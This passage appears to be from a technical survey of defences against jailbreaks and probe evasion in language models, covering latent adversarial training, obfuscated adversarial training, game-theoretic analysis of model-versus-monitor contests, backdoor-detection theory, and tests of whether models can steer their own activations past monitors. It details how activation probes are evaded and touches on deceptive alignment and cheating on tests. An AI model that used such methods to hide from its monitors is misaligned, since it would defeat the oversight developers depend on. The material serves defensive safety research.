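The bound ε limits the length of δ. Without it, the search could replace the activations with those of a completely different input, and the later layers could not recover the original request.

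Suppose a model refuses a request whenever u·h is above zero, where u is a vector of length 1. With ε set to 6, a perturbation can lower u·h by at most 6. The model refuses a harmful request that scores 4 in normal use, but a perturbation can push that score below zero, so training has to raise it above 6. Training may also raise the scores of benign requests that resemble harmful ones, and the model may start to refuse some of them. A larger ε gives a wider safety margin but puts more of the model's ordinary behaviour at risk. Real models aren't linear, but a similar trade-off applies to them.

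Casper and colleagues expect LAT to help with failures that the developer hasn't foreseen. They argue that a model's internal representations are more abstract than its inputs, so a small change to them can trigger a failure that would otherwise require a very unusual input. They are not trying to stop an attacker who can edit activations directly. Some perturbed activations don't correspond to any possible input, so the model also trains on situations that can never occur. Training on these situations is how LAT covers unforeseen failures, but it may also be why LAT can damage a model.

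Their version is untargeted, which means that the search only tries to move the model away from the desired output. If that output is a refusal, a perturbation that makes the model write nonsense counts as a success, although nonsense is harmless. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted form, in which the search steers the model towards a particular bad answer. For a harmful request with a refusal c and a harmful answer r, the search minimises

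−log P(r | δ) − log(1 − P(c | δ))

and the model minimises the same expression with c and r swapped:

−log P(c | δ) − log(1 − P(r | δ))

The model's loss also has a term for benign conversations, which the search doesn't perturb. In the experiments on Llama 3, this term was a KL penalty.

Targeted LAT needs examples of the bad behaviour, but it seems to give better protection. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two forms on Llama 3 8B, untargeted LAT was about as good or slightly worse against most jailbreaks and much worse against prefilling and GCG. However, untargeted LAT did less damage to the model's general performance.

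### The inner and outer loops

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) apply targeted LAT by perturbing the activations at the embedding layer (where tokens first become vectors) and at layers 8, 16 and 24, keeping the norm of the perturbation below 6.

The inner loop holds the model's weights fixed and improves δ. In each of its 16 steps, the search calculates how a small change in δ would affect the loss and moves δ in the most damaging direction:

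δ ← δ + η · ∇_δ [L(refusal) − L(harmful answer)]

The model is unlikely to write an answer with a high loss, so this step makes the refusal less likely and the harmful answer more likely. The step size η is 0.001. If δ exceeds the permitted length, the search shrinks it to that length before the next step.

The outer loop holds δ fixed and trains the model to refuse despite it. It updates only a LoRA adapter and takes four gradient steps for each new perturbation. Once the weights have changed, the old δ may no longer work, so the inner loop searches for a new one. Training lasts 500 steps in total.

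Latent adversarial training (LAT) and retraining a probe on the attacks it missed both alternate between searching for failures and training to fix them. LAT can do this without ever finding a working prompt, whereas probe retraining needs successful attacks to train on.

With 16 inner steps for every four outer ones, about four fifths of the gradient calculations go into the search. LAT still takes much less computation than searching over text. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2, R2D2, a method that trains on GCG attacks, needed more than 700 times as many passes through the model as a combination that included LAT.

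The recipe is short, but tuning it can be hard. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the choice of dataset, layers and perturbation size strongly affected the results. They settled on four evenly spaced layers by trial and error, and searched for a suitable bound on perturbation size in every experiment.

### The original results

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on models with backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input. They put eight backdoors into an image classifier, then trained it further on clean data using either LAT or ordinary adversarial training. They measured each method by the area under its trade-off curve between ordinary accuracy and robustness. LAT improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training, both for unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a small image patch. The advantage was only 1.5%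 when the trigger was a natural feature of the image, and about 1% on a text classifier.

They also found that in some settings, a language model with a backdoor became more responsive to its trigger after LAT or ordinary adversarial training when the training data didn't include the trigger. A developer therefore can't assume that LAT is harmless.

Targeted LAT gave larger gains on language models. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B Instruct. It also shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a measure of general ability. In PAIR, one of the attacks, a second language model keeps rewording the request.

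| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with adversarial training of embeddings and LAT | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

The last row combines LAT with a similar method that perturbs only the embeddings, so the improvement over refusal training isn't due to LAT alone. The absolute success rates are also uncertain. After reading the answers, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automatic grader counted as successful had failed. Another grader put PAIR's success rate against the untrained model at 54% instead of 9%. But it ranked the methods similarly, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

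The effect was much clearer on backdoors. The researchers took five models that gave harmful answers when a trigger was present and trained them without using the trigger. A reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. For one model, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and +2.7 after DPO with LAT.

LAT doesn't seem to remove a capability completely. Sheshadri and colleagues also used it to help make a model forget hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, then trained the model repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. This recovered 60% of the lost performance on average for methods with LAT and 75% for methods without it. The researchers had hoped LAT would remove the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and they say their results support this idea but don't confirm it.

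### A cheaper version for classifiers

Most of LAT's compute goes to the inner loop, which searches for a perturbation. To reduce this compute, He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, run the search on a smaller copy of the model and apply the perturbation it finds to the full model during training. They score each neuron in the MLP blocks by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, which estimates how much the neuron matters to the search. The copy leaves out the 25% of neurons with the lowest scores.

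They also leave the model's own weights unchanged and train only a small correction at one layer. For an activation h, the correction is

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R span a small subspace of the activation space. The correction replaces the part of h inside this subspace with a learned linear function of h and leaves the rest unchanged.

He and colleagues tested the method on language models they had turned into classifiers. The table shows results for judging whether film reviews are positive.

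| Model | Method | Accuracy | GCG success | Computation per step (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | LAT | 95% | 2% | 167.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | low-rank LAT | 98% | 15% | 139.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LAT | 95% | 10% | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | low-rank LAT | 98% | 26% | 39.2 |
| Pythia 1.4B | LAT | 96% | 14% | 28.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | low-rank LAT | 94% | 33% | 19.6 |

The lighter method uses 30% less computation on average than full LAT, but attacks succeed two to eight times as often. This looks like a poor tradeoff for a safety classifier, unless the developer lacks the resources to run full LAT at all. The memory savings may matter more in practice, since peak use fell by 57% to 74%.

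The method also has little room to leave out more neurons. On Pythia, leaving out 25% of the neurons raised the success rate of GCG from 26% to 33%, but leaving out half raised it to 89%. When the 25% were chosen at random, the success rate was 95%. This is probably because perturbations found on a badly damaged copy no longer affect the full model, so training against them does not make it more robust.

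How well the correction works also depends on where it is applied. GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token of the input, and 26% of the time when it covered the last 20. He and colleagues prove that a correction at one token can't in general block the effect of changes at earlier tokens, because attention carries information from those tokens into later layers. Placing the correction in the last layers also worked badly. They haven't yet tested the method on open-ended text, so these results don't show how well it would work on a chatbot.

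### What LAT costs in usefulness

The comparison by Assogba and colleagues is less favourable to LAT on side effects. They built a defence from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The defence finds the features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request and shifts them back while the model runs, without changing the model's weights.

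They compared it with LAT and with circuit breakers, which fine-tune a model so that its activations on harmful content become orthogonal to the original model's. In the table, safety is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score (as a percentage) over 12 kinds of jailbreak. Utility is the average of three scores, which measure MMLU performance, instruction following and fluency. The autoencoder setting is the safest one that kept each of these scores within 10 points of the original model's.

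| Model | Untreated, safety / utility | LAT, safety / utility | Circuit breakers, safety / utility | Sparse autoencoder, safety / utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 83.2 / 34.6 | 63.3 / 70.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 74.1 / 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 86.2 / 50.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 |

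LAT raised safety on every model, but it lowered utility by amounts ranging from 1.7 points on Qwen to 48.3 on Llama. On Llama, the fluency score fell from 99.8 to 31.6 and the instruction-following score from 84.5 to 17.4. Llama's nearly perfect safety score is probably partly due to broken text, which is useless to an attacker.

This seems to contradict the small side effects that Sheshadri and colleagues reported for Llama 3. One explanation is that they tuned the perturbation bound for each experiment, while Assogba and colleagues list a single setting for all four models. The choice of test also matters. On Gemma 2 9B, LAT lowered the MMLU score by only 1.7 points but the instruction-following score by 55.4 points.

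The autoencoder has the practical advantage that developers can change its strength without retraining the model, but it isn't clearly better than LAT. On Qwen, LAT was safer and more useful than the autoencoder setting in the table. Assogba and colleagues say that on Llama the autoencoder reached similar safety to LAT with markedly better utility. This must refer to an intermediate setting, because the strongest one left utility at 31.2, below LAT's 35.9. LAT also had about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the methods.

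### Robust behaviour and readable behaviour

All of these tests measure what the model does under attack. A developer who also runs a probe needs to know whether it can still detect the harmful answers that get through, but LAT's objective has no term for detection. In the linear example above, training raises u·h on harmful requests. If the probe's direction w is at right angles to u, the probe's score can rise or fall without affecting the LAT loss.

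Bailey and colleagues report that the failures of models trained with LAT or circuit breakers are related to obfuscated activations, so hardening a model this way doesn't protect a probe on it from evasion. LAT may still make a model represent harm more clearly in the requests it refuses, since a model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. But the probe matters most when the model has failed to refuse, and in those cases the model may also have failed to represent the request as harmful.

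A model can become much safer even as the probe's recall falls sharply, as an example with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose 1,000 attacks on an ordinary model produce 200 harmful answers and the probe catches 80% of them, leaving 40 undetected. After LAT, the same number of attacks produces 20 harmful answers, but the probe catches only 10% of them, leaving 18 undetected. If the developer instead makes the model easier for the probe to read, the model might still produce 200 harmful answers, of which the probe catches 95%. Only 10 then go undetected, but this helps only if the system blocks or follows up the other 190.

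A developer should report both how often the model gives harmful answers under attack and what share of those answers the monitor catches, because either number alone can make the system look safer or less safe than it is.

There is a little evidence about what LAT does to activations. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) measured how Llama 2 7B's activations differ between the harmful and harmless instructions in each of 100 pairs, then calculated how much of the variation in these differences lies along a few directions.

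| Version of Llama 2 7B | First direction | Second direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Adversarial training of embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 74% |

After LAT, two directions account for about three quarters of the variation in the activation differences between paired harmful and harmless instructions. This percentage measures how similar the differences are from one pair to another. It doesn't show how well a linear probe would work, because a probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the two classes are compared with the spread within each. Abbas and colleagues also plotted the activations at four layers and thought that harmful and harmless instructions looked less separate after LAT. The two sets of instructions come from different datasets, so some of the differences may reflect style or subject matter. The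 researchers studied one old model and didn't fit any probes.

The result suggests that a probe trained before LAT may not work well on the model afterwards, because a direction that used to be minor now accounts for a fifth of the variation. Developers should expect to refit the probe after LAT, as they would after ordinary fine-tuning.

Other ways of hardening a model can be easier on existing probes. Assogba and colleagues show that, once the developer has fixed the settings, their autoencoder defence amounts to adding the same vector v to the activation of every ordinary token at one layer. For a linear probe at that layer,

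z(h + v) = w·h + b + w·v = z(h) + w·v

Every score moves by the same amount, so the developer only has to move the threshold. The correction used by He and colleagues acts at one layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so earlier layers produce the same activations as before for the same text, and probes on them need no repair. Neither defence offers such a guarantee for later layers, and neither study tested a monitor alongside its defence.

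### Training the model to stay readable

Obfuscated adversarial training (OAT) includes the monitor in the training objective. Bailey and colleagues proposed it in the same work that found probes easy to evade. The developer fits a probe to tell harmful activations from benign ones, then freezes it. The developer next searches for cases where the model behaves harmfully but the probe's score is low, and updates the model's weights so that the probe classifies these cases correctly. The search then repeats on the updated model.

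For harmful cases, a simplified form of the objective is

min_θ Σ_i max_{δ_i ∈ A} L(D(h_θ(x_i, δ_i)), 1)

D is the frozen probe, h_θ is the model's activation and A is the set of changes the search can make that leave the behaviour harmful. The objective for retraining a probe on its misses looks similar, but there θ stood for the probe's weights and the model was fixed. A model could satisfy this part of the objective by raising the probe's score on every input, so the developer also has to keep scores on benign inputs low and the model's ordinary outputs unchanged.

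Freezing the probe caused the failure in the harmfulness experiments described earlier because training rewarded the model for lowering the probe's score. OAT rewards the model for raising the score on harmful cases, so a fixed probe gives the optimiser a stable target. The monitor still has to withstand the search for attacks, which the developer runs during training and an attacker may run afterwards with more effort.

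Bailey and colleagues present OAT as an exploratory case study. OAT increased the optimisation needed to fool the probe but didn't make evasion impossible. That could help against users who might lose their accounts after a few alarms, but much less against someone who has the weights and can search for as long as they like.

During OAT, the easiest way for the model to raise a probe's score may be to add a signal along the probe's direction whenever the topic looks dangerous. If the model doesn't need this signal to produce the harmful answer, removing the signal wouldn't stop an attacker from getting that answer. OAT would be much stronger if it made the probe rely on information that the harmful behaviour depends on, but the training objective doesn't require this.

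### A case study of two OAT models

A 2026 case study examined the internals of two Llama 3.2 models trained this way, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Each model has a LoRA adapter and six frozen linear probes at different layers. The researcher first asked whether the adapters had learned to produce the signal that the probes detect.

An adapter can write only within a 64-dimensional space at each point where it adds to the residual stream. The researcher measured how much of the probe's direction lies in that space. The share was 15 to 17 times what a random space of the same size would contain for the 1B model, and 31 to 33 times for the 3B model. In the 1B model's 2,048 dimensions, a random 64-dimensional space would contain about 3% of the probe's direction (by squared length), so the adapter's spaces contain roughly half of it. In the 3B model's 3,072 dimensions, they contain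 about two thirds.

This strong alignment isn't surprising, because an adapter can directly raise a linear probe's score only by adding something along the probe's direction, which the loss rewards. The result shows that the adapters learned to write a signal the probes can detect, but not that the signal will be present when detection depends on it.

The researcher then tested the probes against a bounded search at increasing levels of effort, from three starting points for each of 20 harmful prompts. The threshold allowed a 1% false positive rate on 500 benign examples. The table shows how many of the 60 cases the probes caught and the average StrongREJECT score of the answers.

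| Search steps | 1B, cases caught | 1B, harmfulness | 3B, cases caught | 3B, harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13 of 60 | 0.68 | 37 of 60 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1 of 60 | 0.73 | 21 of 60 | 0.76 |
| 128 | 0 of 60 | 0.77 | 8 of 60 | 0.76 |
| 256 | 0 of 60 | 0.81 | 0 of 60 | 0.81 |

At the largest budget, the probes caught no cases on either model, although the answers were at least as harmful as before. When the search did not optimize against the probes, they caught every case at every budget. A developer who tested an OAT model only on ordinary attacks would therefore have concluded that its monitor was perfect.

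Two other results support the worry that OAT teaches the model to attach a label. First, the probes flagged 95% of the plain harmful requests on the 1B model and all of them on the 3B model, even though both models mostly refused. The probes seem to respond to a dangerous subject at least as much as to a harmful answer. Second, the researcher deleted the part of the adapters' output that lies along the probe's direction. At the smallest budget, this reduced detection more than deleting a random part of the same size did, by 11 percentage points on the 1B model and 8 on the 3B model, while the harmfulness of the answers changed by about 0.03. The adapters add something that helps the probes, but the harmful answers hardly depend on it.

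The case study is weaker evidence about OAT in general. It used one trained model of each size, from a single training seed, and no matched models given the same fine-tuning without OAT. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the detection at 32 steps is due to OAT, or how much harder OAT made evasion. The better results on the 3B model could reflect its size or chance. The 60 cases also come from only 20 prompts. If the prompts are treated as the independent units, zero detections would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%. An automatic grader rated all the answers, and no person checked them.

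The search was also more powerful than most real attackers, since it had full access to the model and the probes. The monitor may have been weaker than necessary because it averaged the probes' scores over all the tokens and all six layers. In the reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier, mean pooling was easier to evade than max pooling. Max pooling might have taken longer to evade here too, although an attacker could adapt the search to it.

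The researcher tested only the six frozen probes, so it isn't clear whether the harmful answers had become unreadable to any probe or only to those six. Fitting a new probe to confirmed cases of evasion would help settle this. If it worked, the developer could add those cases to the probe's training data and run another round of OAT against the improved probe.

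## Whether the contest between model and monitor converges

A developer can repeat any of these defences by finding what the monitor misses, repairing the monitor or the model, and searching again. Whether this process converges depends on what convergence means. It could mean that the weights stop changing, that the monitor's recall on new cases stops falling, or that the unwanted behaviour disappears.

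Any of these can happen without the others. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the frozen probes stopped changing the weights once their loss reached zero, so training had more or less settled, but the models were still harmful. Recall can also stop falling because it has reached zero, and a model can stop giving harmful answers while its weights keep changing.

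A developer who trains the model wants to remove the behaviour and has little reason to care whether the weights converge. An operator who guards a finished model can't stop people from asking for harmful answers, so they need the monitor's recall to stay high enough to be useful.

### The order of play

One way to analyse the contest is as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a monitor x. The opponent, which can be a training process or a person writing prompts, chooses y, a way for the model to produce the harmful behaviour. The payoff f(x, y) is the share of harmful cases that the monitor misses, which the defender tries to minimise and the opponent tries to maximise.

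If the defender commits first and the opponent replies, the share missed is min_x max_y f(x, y). If the opponent commits first, it is max_y min_x f(x, y). Replying is never worse than committing:

max_y min_x f(x, y) ≤ min_x max_y f(x, y)

This holds because, for any x and y, the defender's best reply to y gives at most f(x, y), and the opponent's best reply to x gives at least f(x, y). So no value on the left can exceed any value on the right.

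The order in which two players move can change the outcome by the full range of the payoffs. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) use the payoff sin(x + y), which the defender tries to lower and the opponent tries to raise. If the defender chooses x first, the opponent can always choose a y that makes the payoff 1. If the opponent goes first, the defender can always make it −1. No pair of choices is stable, because at least one player can always gain by changing their choice. Jin et al. also point out that adversarial training has an order, since one player picks a classifier and the other then picks the noise that fools it.

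### Harm that can take N forms

Suppose the model can represent harm in N ways and a monitor covers m of them. The opponent knows how the monitor works and picks an uncovered way whenever there is one. The table shows what different monitors would catch with N = 100 and m = 10.

| Monitor | Recall |
|---|---|
| Covers ten fixed ways | 0% |
| Covers the ten latest misses and forgets older ones | 0% in every round |
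| Draws ten ways at random for each case | 10% |
| Starts with none, adds every miss and forgets nothing | 0% for 100 rounds, then 100% |
| Chooses its ten ways after the opponent has committed | 100% |

The random monitor illustrates a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. As *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) describes it, a player who commits first can guarantee the same payoff as they would get by replying to a rational opponent. For a game with finitely many choices, this holds if both players may randomise and the one who replies knows the other's probabilities but not which choice is drawn.

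Here the contest converges to a recall of m/N. If the defender draws uniformly at random, every way has a 10% chance of being covered, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent chooses uniformly, any ten ways the defender picks will include the right one 10% of the time, so neither player can improve on this. The 10% depends on the opponent not seeing the defender's draw, just as secret keys must stay hidden.

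The monitor that remembers everything does much better in the end, but its recall gives no sign of this beforehand. It misses every case in round 1 and every case in round 99. This bears on the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, where refitted probes still missed new attacks after more than 70 rounds. In terms of the example, the result establishes that N was above 70 for that model and those probes. It can't distinguish an N of 80, where the defender was about to win, from an N of a billion. ("Ways" here means groups of attacks that one round of retraining covers together.)

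The opponent's effort would be little better than recall as a guide, because it too would have risen very little unless the defender was close to finishing. Suppose the opponent tries ways at random until one gets through. If the defender has covered n of the N ways, this takes N/(N − n) attempts on average. After 70 rounds (n = 70), the opponent would need 71 attempts if N were 71, but only 3.3 if it were 100 and 1.08 if it were 1,000.

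N may be large. Suppose harmful activations can vary independently along k directions, and covering one miss covers half the range in each direction. Then N is 2^k, which is about a thousand for 10 directions, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. Even a finite N would not help a defender if it were a billion, because each round requires a confirmed miss.

The example is also too favorable to the monitor that remembers. Some of the N ways may overlap with benign activations, and the monitor can't cover those without raising false alarms. N is also fixed only if the model doesn't change. If training changes the weights, activations the monitor once missed may move elsewhere in activation space, which would make its memory out of date.

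### Why gradient steps carry no guarantee

Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that an equilibrium exists, but two players who each take small steps to improve their own outcomes may not reach it.

Suppose a harmful activation is a single number x, benign activations sit at zero, and the probe's score is w·x. The model moves x to lower the score, and then the defender moves w to raise it:

x ← x − η·w

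w ← w + η·x

Let the step size η be 1, and let x and w both start at 1.

| Round | x after the model's move | Score before refit | w after refit | Score after refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

After six rounds the model and the defender are back where they started, and the cycle repeats forever. The score is never positive after the model's move and never negative after the defender's, so a developer who tested the probe only right after each refit would think it was working.

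Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras prove that players who take turns like this keep circling in any game whose payoff has this form, as long as the steps aren't too large. They circle because a certain quantity never changes, which in the example is x² + w² − x·w and equals 1 in every row. If the players moved simultaneously, they would spiral outwards, and here their distance from zero would grow by about 41% per round.

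The equilibrium of this game is x = 0 and w = 0. At that point the harmful activation is identical to the benign ones and the probe detects nothing, so convergence would be the worst outcome for the defender. This is partly because the example gives the model no harmless option and no penalty for hiding.

The average of the players' moves can converge even when the moves themselves don't. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) shows that if such a game has a balance point in the interior of the players' choices, the average of their moves over T steps approaches that point at a rate of 1/T, given a small constant step size. In the table, both x and w average exactly zero over the six rounds. But a developer deploys the last model, not an average of them all, and averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't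 average their behaviour.

Language models fit these assumptions even less well, because the payoff isn't linear in their weights. According to *STay-ON-the-Ridge* (2022), no known method based on gradient descent was guaranteed to reach even a local equilibrium in such games, and every known method cycled or otherwise failed on some fairly simple examples. The paper proposes a method that is guaranteed to reach one when the payoff is smooth, but it uses second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a large model.

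Training against a refitted probe may still converge rather than cycle, since developers usually train neural networks successfully without theoretical guarantees. But the theory doesn't show that it will, so anyone who expects convergence needs evidence from experiments.

### Detecting tampering is nearly as hard as resisting it

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that, at least for bounded changes to an input, looking for signs of tampering is not much easier than looking for harm, so switching to it would do little to help a defender avoid the contest.

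A classifier must label every input, while a detector can also reject one. The opponent can replace an input x with any point within a distance ε of it, including x itself. The classifier fails on x if it mislabels any of these points. The detector fails on x if it mislabels any of them or rejects the original x, but it may reject altered inputs without failing. A system's robust risk is the share of inputs on which it fails.

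Tramèr's theorem turns a detector with robust risk β at distance ε into a classifier with robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. On inputs that nobody has changed, the classifier makes no more errors than the detector did. It works as follows:

1. Run the detector, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for a point that it doesn't reject, and use that point's label.
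3. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose the detector doesn't fail on x, and the opponent moves x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 will find a point the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the changed input. Any point it finds is also within ε/2 of the changed input, so it is within ε of x. The detector gives no wrong labels within that distance, so the label is right.

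The proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality (going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B). The search is usually far too slow for anyone to deploy this classifier. But the classifier needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that the robustness of current classifiers seems limited more by data than by computation. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector robust at ε. The option to reject inputs therefore roughly doubles the distance a defence can handle.

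Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. One detector for small photographs was claimed to have a robust accuracy of at least 75% at a distance of 2.9. This would imply a classifier with the same robust accuracy at half that distance, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors he examined implied similar breakthroughs in classification, which their developers had never claimed. Most of the developers hadn't tested against adaptive attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

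The theorem only partly applies to probes. A harmfulness probe sorts activations into two classes and has no option to reject, so making it robust to attack is already a classification problem. The result matters more for a monitor that flags unusual activations, because it implies that detecting obfuscation is not much easier than classifying correctly despite it. Even then, the theorem assumes that the attacker can shift activations by at most ε. An attacker who rewrites a prompt has no such limit, and training changes the model rather than its input.

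### What theory establishes about hidden triggers

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a game that comes closer to monitoring a model as it runs. The attacker and defender play it with functions from some class F that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
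2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f*, which gives a different answer from f on x* but differs from it on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

The defender gets a complete description of the function. Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that differ on a few inputs, and the defender would have no way to tell which was the original.

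With unlimited computation, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible combination. As this number grows, the highest probability with which the defender can win is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is tiny compared with 1/VC(F), and otherwise does not. The winning method trains a new function on a small sample of the given function's answers, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the given function on the input, the defender raises an alarm.

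The theorems about defenders with limited time are more relevant to probes, which have to be fast:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn F from examples, an efficient defence exists for F, provided that ε is small enough.
- If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for Boolean circuits of polynomial size. (One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a circuit so that no efficient method can tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from.)

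In the second case, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss. A probe is an efficient defender that reads a function's intermediate values, so the theorem applies to probes too.

This result concerns the worst case. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. The defender in the game also lacks labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which developers usually have. In the construction, such examples would have nothing in common, because the two functions differ on a single random input, whereas harmful requests have a lot in common.

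Christiano and colleagues also found a case where looking inside the model works very well. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up. An input that ends unusually deep has probably reached a special case that somebody added. The check takes no longer than running the tree once, and it needs no training data. They call defences of this kind "mechanistic", and a probe that read how a model reached its answer would be similar.

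However, they also give a formula that misbehaves on exactly one input even though each of its gates receives ordinary patterns. A monitor that checked each gate separately for rare patterns would miss this. They suggest that a defence might have to rewrite the formula before checking it.

Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) were interested in models that behave well in training and badly elsewhere. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges the weakness of the analogy. An opponent with no constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic, and a real model's trigger would depend on its reasoning rather than on chance. The vote among newly trained copies may therefore fail, because learning itself produced the problem.

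### Whether the model always wins

The argument that the model will eventually win holds only if all three of its premises are true: many representations evade the monitor, the optimiser can find them, and using them does not reduce the model's performance.

There is good evidence that obfuscated activations are plentiful. Bailey and colleagues describe them as widespread rather than rare, and the 70 rounds of failed retraining support this. They studied activations that evade particular monitors on particular models, but a defender would still be unwise to assume that obfuscated activations are scarce.

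An optimiser with gradients through a frozen probe finds these activations easily, while reinforcement learning mostly failed to find them against max-pooled probes. A model might also learn to produce them during a conversation, without any training. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* by showing models a score computed from their own activations after every turn and asking them to raise or lower it.

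When the models could write whatever they liked, one moved its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale and another by 11. But when other models of similar skill wrote the sentences for them, the scores moved about as much. So the successful models had probably learned which sentences score well, and there was no sign that they had special access to their own activations.

The researchers then forced each model to repeat the same sentence for 30 turns, so that only its activations could change. They asked for a higher score in some sessions and a lower one in others, and used sessions with random scores to remove ordinary drift. Three of ten models showed some control. By the last turn, Qwen3.5-27B scored 1.8 points higher when asked for a high score than when asked for a low one. The same gap was 1.1 points on Qwen3.6-27B and only 0.4 on Gemma-4-31B. For the other seven, it was never more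 than 0.2 in either direction.

Those scores came from 42 general measurements of the activations, few of which resemble a safety monitor. When Baldelli and colleagues repeated the test with eight models and six actual monitors, including one for deception, only Qwen3.5-27B showed control over the score, an effect of about one point that came from raising it. On average across the monitors, no model lowered the score when asked to, and some raised it instead. Letting the models reason before each repetition produced no lasting control either, though those results were much noisier.

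This is evidence against the idea that current models can hide from a probe at will. The models had only 9 to 32 billion parameters, though, and the researchers don't rule out that larger ones may have more control. The test also doesn't show what training can do to a model's activations. A more immediate concern for operators is that the monitors' scores on the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. A threshold chosen on short conversations could therefore fail in long ones even if no one is trying to evade the monitor.

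The premise that a model can evade monitors without performing worse looks weakest. Bailey and colleagues found an "obfuscation tax" when they tested monitors that detect whether a model is writing SQL, a language for querying databases. The model could evade the monitors and still write SQL, but its code was wrong more often. This makes sense if the monitor uses information that the model needs for the task. The effect probably varies a lot between tasks, because jailbreaks still had a 90% success rate with evasion. A few mistakes are more likely to make a database query useless than a harmful answer.

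Even a modest loss of performance from evading a monitor can change what a model learns. Suppose a model can pass a coding test 75% of the time by solving it honestly and 90% of the time by cheating. If evading the monitor lowers the success rate of cheating to 70%, honest solutions succeed more often, even though the monitor can be beaten. If the model can solve the test honestly only 5% of the time, cheating remains the better strategy despite the same loss. Small losses also compound over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error 61% of the time, but only 22% of the time if its accuracy per step falls to 97%.

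It isn't clear how much of the skill a model loses through obfuscation would stay lost over long training, since an optimiser that can change the weights might also restore it. Nobody seems to have measured this. The claim that the model always beats the monitor fits cases where the behaviour is simple, the monitor stays fixed, and the opponent has gradients and plenty of time. It becomes less convincing as each of these conditions changes, so it is too strong as a general claim.

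### Why the developer plays a different game

An outside attacker moves last, can search for as long as it takes to get past the deployed monitor, and needs to succeed only once. A developer who trains a model against a probe can change nearly all of these conditions.

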